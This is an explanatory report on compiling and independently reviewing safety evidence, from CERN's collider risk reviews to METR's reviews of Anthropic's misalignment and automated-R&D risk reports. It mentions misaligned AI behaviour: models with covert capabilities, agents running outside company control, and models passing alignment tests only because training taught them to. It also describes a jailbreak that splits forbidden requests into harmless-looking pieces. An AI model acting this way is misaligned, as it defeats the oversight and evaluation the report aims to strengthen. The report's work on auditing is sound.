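The case for safety changed several times. In 1999, physicists responding to worries about RHIC, an earlier collider in New York State, said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make black holes. Two years later, two teams of theorists calculated that the LHC might make them if space has hidden extra dimensions. CERN's management then asked for a safety study. Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2003), in *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC*, accepted that black holes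 might form but argued that they would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation. Most physicists believed this effect was real, but no experiment had confirmed it. In 2004 William Unruh, who had helped to establish the theory, co-wrote a paper calling it "an open question" whether real black holes emit such radiation. He later told the New York Times that the LHC's critics had missed his point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

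CERN's management commissioned a new review. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) still expected black holes to evaporate, but they added an argument that would hold even if this was wrong. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have hit the Earth with at least the LHC's energy so often that their collisions are equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes. This argument is not enough on its own, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made by two beams colliding head-on might stay. Mangano and the Californian physicist Steven Giddings therefore turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop fast black holes. They identified eight surviving white dwarfs that dangerous black holes would have destroyed long ago.

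| Document | Authors | Case against danger from black holes | Wording of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety study, 2003 | Six physicists, one of them at CERN | They would evaporate | No "conceivable risk" |
| Giddings and Mangano's paper, 2008 | One physicist at CERN, one in California | Old, dense stars have survived | No "risk of any significance" |
| Safety review, 2008 | Five physicists, four of them listed at CERN, including Mangano | They would evaporate, and the stars have survived in any case | "No conceivable danger" |
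| Scientific Policy Committee's report, 2008 | Five physicists from outside CERN | The safety review is right | "No danger of whatever kind" |

The most persistent critic, law professor Eric Johnson, thinks the pattern of confident assurances, setbacks and new arguments could suggest that the physicists began with their conclusion (*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, 2017). But new theories had raised new questions, so physicists who wanted the right answer would also have changed their arguments. Johnson also writes that CERN stopped relying on evaporation after 2004. The 2008 review contradicts this, since Ellis and colleagues present evaporation as the expected outcome and use the stars as a backup argument.

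Johnson's criticism of the authors' independence is stronger. CERN (2008) described the 2003 study as the work of independent scientists, and said that a committee of 20 independent external scientists had checked the 2008 review. But CERN's management commissioned both studies, and Mangano helped write the 2008 review and the paper on which it depended. Johnson's earlier article, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), adds that Giddings already had approval for a visiting post at CERN while he was working on the paper. Outside scientists wrote the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, but they advise CERN's governing council. More detached experts were scarce, because by CERN's account half the world's particle physicists do research there.

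In 2010 John Ellis, the review's first author, gave critics further grounds for complaint when he told Physics World that such reviews were "a foregone conclusion". His full remark is less damaging, because he said that the cosmic-ray argument always answers new worries and that people still have a right to expect CERN to show that its safety arguments are valid. The RHIC assurances had drawn similar complaints. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the physicist Francesco Calogero thought those assurances lacked candour.

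A conflict of interest does not make the physics wrong, and outsiders could check the argument about white dwarfs without trusting CERN. At least one outsider, the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga, did so, and argued in 2008 that it might not apply to some kinds of black hole. Giddings and Mangano answered one of his two main objections within 19 days. Ord and colleagues praise the use of separate arguments, because if one fails another may still hold. But they concluded that the 2008 review should not settle the question, because nobody had estimated the chance that all the arguments were flawed or how dangerous the collider would be if they were.

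The RHIC case supports their caution. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. When they corrected for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so by their calculation the collider was safe despite the flaw in the original argument.

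### Tests of structured reasoning

A fixed structure makes evidence easier to check but does not reliably improve judgements. The best-known structured method in intelligence work is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), devised by the CIA analyst Richards Heuer. An analyst lists the possible explanations in the columns of a table and the evidence in the rows, then rates how consistent each item is with each explanation. The analyst then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

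In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) randomly assigned 227 Canadian graduates to use ACH or no special method. In six invented cases, each person read about a suspect's criminal record and the statements of two informants of varying reliability, then gave probabilities for two hypotheses. The researchers checked whether the answers were coherent, for example whether the two probabilities added up to 100% and whether cases with the same structure got similar answers.

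The ACH group did no better than the other group on any of these checks. People in both groups often gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%, and they changed their minds too little in response to evidence. ACH users also tended to treat a statement that gave a 50% chance of something as support for it, although such a statement favours neither side.

The experiment's cases had no correct answers, so it did not measure accuracy, and its participants were not professional analysts. Karvetski and Mandel summarize earlier studies that partly fill these gaps. In one, intelligence analysts told to use ACH were less coherent and slightly less accurate than colleagues who were not. In another, ACH users counted two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as if they were independent, and making the overlap more obvious worsened the error. Noting in an evidence record that two sources share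 an origin may therefore not be enough, and it is safer for the compiler to merge them into one entry. These studies are evidence against relying on a table of ratings, but they provide little evidence about the other parts of a record because none tested source trails or independent review.

The debate over the origin of COVID-19 tested structured reasoning on a real and much harder question. Saar Wilf, the founder of Rootclaim, argued that the virus leaked from a laboratory, and Peter Miller argued that it came from animals. Wilf, Miller, the two judges, Alexander and another viewer, Daniel Filan, each calculated the probabilities, and their six results differed by 23 orders of magnitude. FLF calls the calculations independent, but two came from the debaters and the other four from people who had followed the same debate.

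Most of the spread came from Miller. On one slide he multiplied the odds for about twenty features and reached a chance of 1 in 5 × 10²⁵ for a laboratory leak. Alexander first wrote that Miller was partly joking, then said in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* that the numbers were "100% trolling" and apologized for misrepresenting them. Without Miller, the estimates differ by about seven orders of magnitude. The estimates from the four people who were not debating differ by a factor of 50. A difference of that size can still reverse a close decision, since one person could put the chance of a leak at 88% and another at 12%.

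Such gaps also grow when analysts treat related features as independent. Alexander gives the example of two unusual choices that a laboratory might make when altering a virus, with odds of 1 in 10 and 1 in 20. The odds of both are 1 in 200 only if scientists who make one are no more likely to make the other.

The debaters also treated error differently. Wilf said he could have argued for a one-in-a-million chance that an unusual feature of the virus evolved naturally, but used 1 in 20 to allow for mistakes in his own reasoning. Miller used 1 in 10,000 for one of his main points without a similar allowance. Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, complained that the judges had effectively averaged the two sides, which favored extreme numbers. The judges denied relying only on the calculations, so averaging may not explain their verdict. But the comparison was unfair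 if only one side's figures included an allowance for error.

*What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that "lab leak" covers many different stories, under which the evidence would be more or less likely, and that analysts must also decide what counts as evidence. Two people can therefore use the same formula correctly and still answer different questions.

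The calculations let readers see the disagreement and where it came from, but they may not have made it worse. Alexander notes that if two people are each 99% sure of opposite answers, their odds already differ by a factor of about 10,000, even if neither has written down a number. The spread of estimates also doesn't show who was right, because there is no agreed answer to compare them with. Alexander proposes a better test of Rootclaim's method, in which five people are trained to use it and then checked to see whether they reach the same answers without comparing notes. Anyone who proposes a standard way of weighing evidence for release decisions could run the same test.

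### Wording uncertainty for decision-makers

Words such as "likely" often lead readers to misunderstand an estimate, which makes even a careful one of little use. Karvetski and Mandel had to ask what probability each participant attached to such words before they could check the answers. A record should give a number or range beside each such word, and state the event and period the estimate covers.

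Readers also confuse upper limits with estimates. Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* criticizes two teams that assessed RHIC. According to Kent, one team used astronomical evidence to show that ten years of operation had less than a 1-in-50-million chance of destroying the Earth. This was an upper limit, so the true risk could have been zero. But the team added that running the collider for 500 million years would be safe. That is 50 million ten-year periods, over which the same limit allows up to a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

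The other team described an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 as "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the phrase after Kent objected. They still thought a disaster was impossible on theoretical grounds alone, which Kent considers a defensible view. He recommends stating the stakes as well as the probability. With about six billion people alive, a 1-in-50-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths, which sounds much less reassuring. He also wants people to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment.

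Wording can become stronger as a finding moves up an organization. Johnson points out that Giddings and Mangano found no "significant" risk, Ellis and colleagues found no "conceivable" danger, and the Scientific Policy Committee excluded "any possibility" of it. CERN's chief scientific officer then told the public that the collider was "perfectly safe". A record can prevent this with a rule that nobody may strengthen a conclusion when summarizing it without adding evidence.

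Some common phrases and clearer alternatives are:

| Phrase | How a reader could misunderstand it | Clearer version |
|---|---|---|
| "The risk is low" | One reader thinks of 1%, another of 20% | "We put the chance at 5% to 10% over the next year" |
| "The risk is below 1 in 1,000" | The risk is about 1 in 1,000 | "The evidence rules out a risk above 1 in 1,000. We have no estimate of the actual risk" |
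| "The risk is one in a billion" | The figure allows for mistakes in the argument | "One in a billion if our argument is sound; about one in ten million if we allow for a flaw" |
| "We are 90% confident in each of the five claims" | The conclusion is 90% certain | "The chance that all five are true is 59% if they are independent, and between 50% and 90% if we don't know" |
| "We found no evidence of harm" | Someone looked thoroughly | "We ran 300 tests and found no harm. None of them used split requests" |

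The statement should also connect the uncertainty to the decision. In the Heron case, it would be easy to write that the model had failed, because the security firm's 4% success rate was above the 1% limit. But with only 50 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%, which includes rates on both sides of the limit. Northgate's safety director could be told:

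> An outside firm got attack code from Heron 1.0 in 2 of 50 attempts by splitting its requests. The true success rate for this method could plausibly be from 0.5% to 14%, so we do not know whether Heron meets the 1% limit. Our own 300 tests do not help, because none used split requests. If an outside team makes 299 such attempts and none succeeds, we will treat the limit as met.

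## How independent reviewers check a record

Northgate cannot settle the doubt about Heron 1.0 by running another test, because the doubt is about how Northgate tests. It needs an outside team to make the 299 attempts, and the security firm, the customers and any regulator all have to trust that team. Truly independent reviewers are still unusual in AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers normally share non-public information with outsiders under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can then influence what the reviewers examine, when they examine it and what they publish.

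### Choosing the reviewer

A developer that picks its own reviewer can approach several candidates, find out which is likely to be lenient, and hire that one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this. It would also help if the record listed every reviewer the developer approached and gave the reasons some did not take part. Anthropic chose Katie Moussouris to review Amazon's report on Fable 5, so readers cannot tell whether a reviewer chosen by the Commerce Department would have agreed with her.

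Paying reviewers a fixed fee, whatever their verdict, removes the direct incentive to give a favorable one, but a reviewer who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be agreeable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, avoids this problem by refusing fees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its latest work at the company, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

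Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is the difficult condition to meet. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees work in Anthropic's offices on equipment the company supplied. METR could survive without Anthropic's money, but it could not do this job without Anthropic's continued cooperation.

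A reviewer needs the right to publish an unfavourable verdict without permission, to disclose that the company removed material, and to say whether the verdict depends on that material. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards, but the public knows its opinion only from Anthropic. If CAISI had published even a one-page verdict, readers would not need to rely on Anthropic's paraphrase.

A reviewer also has to understand the subject, and few people understand all of it. Someone who can judge whether a software flaw is easy to exploit may know nothing about export law or how a company makes decisions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organizations form consortia or subcontract the work they cannot do themselves. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face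 has an interest here, since according to Anthropic the two companies are in early discussions about evaluation work.

Reviewers should declare friendships and past jobs as well as financial interests. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. A declaration is most useful when it names the people and the claims affected. For example, a reviewer whose close friend works on Anthropic's alignment team could check the claims about computer security instead of those about alignment. Brundage and colleagues would also require a waiting period when someone moves between a developer and an auditor, in either direction.

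Srivastava rates the independence of each piece of evidence on a scale from I0 to I3, and uses a separate scale for how well a safeguard works. This is sensible because having an independent party run a badly designed test does not fix its design.

### Four levels of assurance

Two reviews can reach the same verdict after very different amounts of checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence a review deserves:

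| Level | What the reviewers can vouch for | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of one system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
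| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with still less taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | All of this, and that the company has not deceived them about anything important | Not yet feasible |

The levels differ mainly in what reviewers must assume. An AAL-1 reviewer who receives a test log usually has to assume that it is complete. An AAL-4 reviewer would need a way to detect whether the company had hidden a second log, and Brundage and colleagues think nobody can yet do this reliably. Attestation by server chips could show which system was running, but it would not reveal that managers had agreed to leave out a bad result.

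The levels apply to a whole company because a model can cause harm without going on sale, for example if someone steals it or it misbehaves while doing internal work. A reviewer might test Heron 1.0 thoroughly at AAL-1 and still know nothing about how Northgate protects the weights. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

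### Access and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what is often just called "access" into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. It combines these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which are different from the assurance levels.

At AL1, reviewers have black-box access, which means they can only send the model requests and read its answers, with little background information. This suits a small update to an existing model. At AL2, they also get substantial information and limited access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Charnock and colleagues suggest this level for a model much more capable than the last. At AL3, reviewers get comprehensive information and access to the whole system, including the ability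 to retrain it. This might suit a model with a step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the reviewers' results.

The three levels are an attempt to interpret the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. The code mentions "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, and Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. Under this reading, a company following "best practice" gives reviewers AL1, the lowest level of access.

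Weak access mostly produces false reassurance. A reviewer who can use only the public version of a model may see a safeguard refuse and learn nothing about whether the model could have done the task. Reviewers can avoid this if the developer gives them a version without refusals and switches off the classifiers, but they then need to test the safeguards separately. Limits on how many requests a customer can send may also keep the test too small to be informative.

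Reviewers' time is often as limited as their access. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organization, and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest assessments in their range took more than 20 working days. Suppose that a tester needs half an hour to split one forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and try it on Heron 1.0. The 299 attempts would take about 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. A tester with only one week could make 80. Even if none succeeded, the result would rule out only success rates above about 3.7%, which is not enough for a 1% limit. A short release schedule can therefore make it impossible for reviewers to show that a model meets the limit.

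### Going through the record, in order

The order below suits most records. It starts with the checks that need only the documents, so that the reviewer does not spend weeks rerunning a test that supports no important claim.

1. Check that the record is complete, with no field missing from any entry and a reason for anything the public part leaves out.
2. Trace a sample of claims to their origins, and compare the wording at each step. METR (2026) found that Anthropic, when summarizing a staff survey in its February risk report, had counted one missing answer as a "no".
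3. Rerun the tests on which the decision depends. The first run should copy the original version and settings, to see whether the result was real. Later runs should change them, to see whether it holds more widely.
4. Search for counter-evidence that the record omits. The reviewer asks for a list of every test anyone ran on the model, including the abandoned ones, and compares it with the tests in the record. Critics and junior staff are worth asking in private. For Fable 5, a reviewer would also have contacted the other companies that called officials.
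5. Attack the argument. The reviewer accepts all the evidence as true and looks for a way in which the conclusion could still be false. Northgate's claim tree fails here because it never mentions theft of the weights.
6. Give a verdict on each claim. This means answering two questions separately: whether the claim is probably true, and whether the record contains enough evidence to establish it.
7. Let the record's author reply. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. The reviewer should publish both versions of any verdict that changes, with the reason.
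8. Record dissent. A reviewer who disagrees with the rest of the team signs a separate statement, and says which claim the disagreement is about.

The two questions in step 6 matter because their answers can differ. A reviewer may know from other evidence that a model is too weak to be dangerous, and still think the developer's report does not show it. If the reviewer writes only "we agree", the developer has no reason to improve the report, even though the next model may be strong enough to be dangerous.

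Steps 3 and 4 take the most time, and a company can prevent them by giving the reviewer only a finished document. A review should state which steps the reviewer completed, because readers often assume that a document labelled "independently reviewed" has passed all of them.

### How many claims to check

A reviewer rarely has time to trace every claim. If a fraction p of the claims are faulty and the reviewer checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one fault is:

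1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of a record's claims are faulty, a reviewer who checks 30 at random has about a 79% chance of finding at least one fault (1 − 0.95^30), and a reviewer who checks 60 has about a 95% chance. This formula treats each draw as independent. In a record of 200 claims, 10 of them faulty, the chances rise slightly to 81% and 97% because the reviewer never draws the same claim twice.

Reviewers need much larger samples to find rarer faults. If only 1% of claims are faulty, checking 60 claims gives a 45% chance of finding at least one faulty claim. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 checks, the same number as in the Heron test, because both calculations use the same formula.

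These figures also assume that the reviewer recognizes every fault in the sample. If a tired or rushed reviewer notices only 70% of them, the chance of finding at least one falls from 79% to 66% in a sample of 30 claims, and from 95% to 88% in a sample of 60. At two hours per claim, a sample of 60 would take one person three weeks, which creates a temptation to rush.

Even if a reviewer checks 60 claims and finds nothing wrong, up to about 5% of all the claims in the record could be faulty, at 95% confidence. If the reviewer finds 2 faults in 30 claims, the best estimate of the fault rate is 7%, but the plausible range is about 1% to 22%. Checking a second sample is then more useful than arguing about whether the two faults were bad luck.

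Random sampling gives every claim the same chance of being checked, however important it is. Suppose one claim out of 200 would reverse the decision if it were false. A random sample of 30 has only a 15% chance of including it. The reviewer should therefore check every claim that could change the decision, and sample the others at random to find out how careful the compiler was. The reviewer should draw the sample after the compiler has finished, so that nobody knows in advance which entries will be checked. If many claims depend on one document, checking that document first is quicker than waiting for it to come up in the sample.

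### METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic

The best public example is METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a long section on whether the company's models might cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend. The section covers Mythos 5, an unnamed "Model 2" and the company's other models. It is organized much like a claim tree, with eight main claims, two of which divide into four smaller ones. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Other claims are that unknown, severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely, and that harm from milder forms is likely to be mitigated. Anthropic also included a review by its own model, Claude, but this does not replace an outside review.

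*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They could challenge the report's argument and see material left out of the public version, but they could not trace its claims to logs and interviews or rerun the company's tests. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. After Anthropic suggested changes to a draft, METR clarified some wording and improved some of its methodology without altering any conclusion.

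METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. But it based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's reason for agreeing that the risk is low matters more than the agreement itself. METR relies mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and that argument gets weaker with each stronger model, whereas a safeguard can keep working as models improve, at least for a while. Anthropic's own list of limitations begins with the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. If they do, METR's main reason for thinking the risk low would also be weaker. Recording this review as "METR agrees: low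 risk" would be accurate but would omit METR's reason, which is what a decision-maker most needs to know.

After seeing examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, METR's reviewers thought one safeguard, the company's monitoring of its models, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without an outside reviewer, readers could not have known that the redactions made the monitoring look better. Readers still cannot see the examples or judge how serious they are, so they have to rely on METR's judgment for this part of the verdict.

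Anthropic published its announcement about evaluators five days before this review, so the announcement was not a response to it. By then, the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to its own employees'. Jurkovic and colleagues had started work before that and expected different terms in future.

### The reviews before and after

METR had begun reviewing these reports a year earlier. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the models of summer 2025 was very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic published it with an internal review and one from METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the conclusion. METR's reviewers had read redacted and unredacted drafts, sent the company written questions and interviewed staff, so in some respects they had better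 access for the pilot than METR had for its lighter review the following October.

In March 2026, METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March (METR, 2026). Keeping the reviews separate lets readers see which version each verdict applies to. According to the full review, METR supplemented the company's evidence with its own measurement of how long a software task the model could complete and early results from several unreleased tests. A reviewer with its own evidence can notice when a company's account is too favourable or too pessimistic.

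METR's May review is the harshest of those with detailed public findings. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey of staff who used the model, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR objected that the survey was small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that its framing could have influenced the replies. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also found that Anthropic's argument did not consider that AI might greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

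METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the risk report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is an updated version, written to cover the changes Anthropic planned to make to its report. METR published it alongside the original review and recommended the original to readers because it assessed the report Anthropic had first sent.

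METR used its new access to produce two documents on 5 November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers the August risk report. In it, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The longer *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how fast the company's research is speeding up.

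For this work, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews with its staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny's account, the result varied widely with the choice of method. The main benchmark measure gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, reasonable alternative analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

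| METR's review in 2026 | What METR examined | Verdict on the risk | Main criticism or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, automated research | The report, extra non-public material and METR's own tests | Very low | The report's evidence does not establish this |
| October, misalignment | The internal report only | Low, as a best guess | The report is far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment |
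| November, automated research | A private version of the report, internal data and interviews | Low | The models may have crossed the early warning threshold |

METR had better access for its November account, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR could state those conclusions freely. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The October review is easier for readers to check because it had no redactions, though its reviewers had seen only one document. For anyone who trusts METR, the heavily redacted November account is better evidence about the risk because its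 reviewers had seen far more.

All these reviews ended in agreement that the risk was low, at least where the verdict is on record in detail. Anthropic's conclusions may have been right, and METR's readiness to criticize the reasoning suggests it wasn't just being polite. But the reviews give little indication of what would happen if METR concluded that the risk was high, because the company would then have a much stronger motive to redact or delay the review, or to end the arrangement.

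One way to test a reviewer is to compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined the risk that AI agents inside a company might set themselves up to run outside its control. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the companies had withheld from readers anything important to the report's conclusions. If one company refused to allow such a statement while its competitors accepted it, readers would ask why.

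### How often reviewers agree

If two competent reviewers would reach different verdicts on the same record, a developer's choice of reviewer can decide the outcome. Researchers in other fields have measured how often reviewers disagree in this way.

Medical researchers rate the quality of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low with a system called GRADE. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues asked 25 people to rate the evidence for 16 medical outcomes, first by general impression and then with GRADE (*The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence of quantitative evidence syntheses*, 2013). General impressions had a reliability of about 0.3, where 1 means perfect agreement. With GRADE, reliability rose to 0.66 among students and 0.72 among members of the group that maintains the system. Having pairs of raters discuss their ratings and agree on one did not improve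 reliability further.

This result supports structured methods more than the studies of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses do, since the structured method did not help in those studies. GRADE lists reasons for lowering or raising a rating, such as a small sample or inconsistent results, so two raters at least look for the same problems. But reliable ratings can still be inaccurate, because people who apply the same rule can all make the same mistake.

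Independent reviewers of research papers often disagree. In 2014, the organizers of the NeurIPS conference sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%, and that each committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The conference accepted a little under a quarter of submissions, so two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on about 35%. The organizers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions, and *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of them.

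Conference reviewers choose the best papers for a limited number of places, which is partly a matter of taste. Whether 2 in 50 attempts succeeded is a much narrower question, so reviewers of an evidence record should agree more often about single claims like this than about whether a model is safe enough to release. This expectation should be tested, which would take little effort. A developer could give the ten most important claims to two reviewers who do not confer, and publish both sets of verdicts.

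It is unknown whether independent challenge leads to better release decisions. Such challenge is central to R-BED, which includes an independent challenge of safeguards and a separate test that monitoring works. Srivastava says that nobody has validated any of the scheme's components, and he leaves seven hypotheses for others to test.

### Who should choose the evaluator

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators such as METR and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argues that the comparison is badly misleading because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. Gyges writes that an accountant with similar personal ties to a client would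 probably have to withdraw from the audit.

METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which is some evidence against the charge that friendship makes METR lenient. The objection about authority is stronger, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic decides whether METR stays, unless one of the proposals now before Congress changes that. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. This is a good argument for giving evaluators deep access, but it does not show that the company should select them.

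The evidence on what happens when companies choose their own inspectors is unusually good, though it comes from factories. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. Some kept the old system, in which each plant chose and paid its auditor. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements.

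Under the old system, in which plants chose their auditors, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. Under the new system, which assigned auditors at random, they were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants in that group then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. Pollution is also easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, so false reports are easier to catch. Still, auditors from the same profession behaved very differently once the plants stopped choosing them.

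An evaluation clearinghouse would apply the same idea to AI. It would stand between developers and evaluators and might work like this:

1. Developers pay into a common fund, in proportion to their size or the number of models they release.
2. The clearinghouse keeps a list of qualified evaluators, with their declared conflicts.
3. When a developer plans a release, the clearinghouse assigns an evaluator at random from those with the right expertise and no serious conflict.
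4. It pays a fixed fee and sets the access, the minimum time and the rules on redaction in advance.
5. A second evaluator repeats part of the work on some reviews, without the first knowing which.

The developer could challenge an assignment by citing a specific conflict, such as an evaluator who advises a competitor, but it could not just ask for someone else. Brundage and colleagues do not go this far in their main recommendations. They call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, for an accreditation programme, and for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US body that inspects accounting firms. That body could discipline a careless auditor, but the company would still choose its own auditor.

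Assigning evaluators has met resistance in finance. After credit-rating agencies paid by bond issuers gave high ratings to bonds that later failed, the US Senate voted in 2010 for a board that would have assigned agencies to the issuers of certain bonds. The final law ordered a study instead, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the board.

The cost of a clearinghouse is easier to estimate than its benefits. METR's eleven-week review at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks and covered one subject. Four reviews of that size each year at each of four companies would need roughly ten people working full time, plus computing power. Leading AI developers can afford this, but a small developer with one model might not be able to. The clearinghouse would then have to accept a smaller contribution from it or reserve full reviews for the most dangerous releases. The developer's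 staff also lose time answering questions and setting up secure access. Charnock and colleagues think a dedicated liaison and standard protocols would reduce this.

Secrecy is a more serious objection. Someone who can retrain a model and inspect its safety classifiers learns how to get round them, and an evaluator who visits several companies may unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Attackers also target outsiders' own computers. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public models and used up a lot of credit. In May they probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

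A clearinghouse could assign the evaluator and set the terms while the evidence stays on the developer's premises. Evaluators would read it in a supervised room or use temporary accounts that show them only what they need. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries already do this. The arrangement protects developers' secrets well and avoids storing them all in one place, which would attract more skilled attackers. However, it gives the developer some control over what the evaluators find, so the agreed terms would have to include a right to request more evidence.

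In the short term, the shortage of experts is the hardest objection to address with money. Assigning reviewers at random helps little if only two or three organizations can do the work, and people with the right skills have often worked for an AI company or know people who work at one. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the pool further. Accreditation could enlarge it over several years, as could consortia that pair AI specialists with auditors from other fields.

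The researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that most of the necessary methods exist yet. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies do not make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment benchmark only because training taught it to pass. Evaluators then have to rely on their own judgement, which is hard for others to correct or build on when it is opaque. Cotra wants the evidence to be public wherever possible, so that many researchers can work out better methods.

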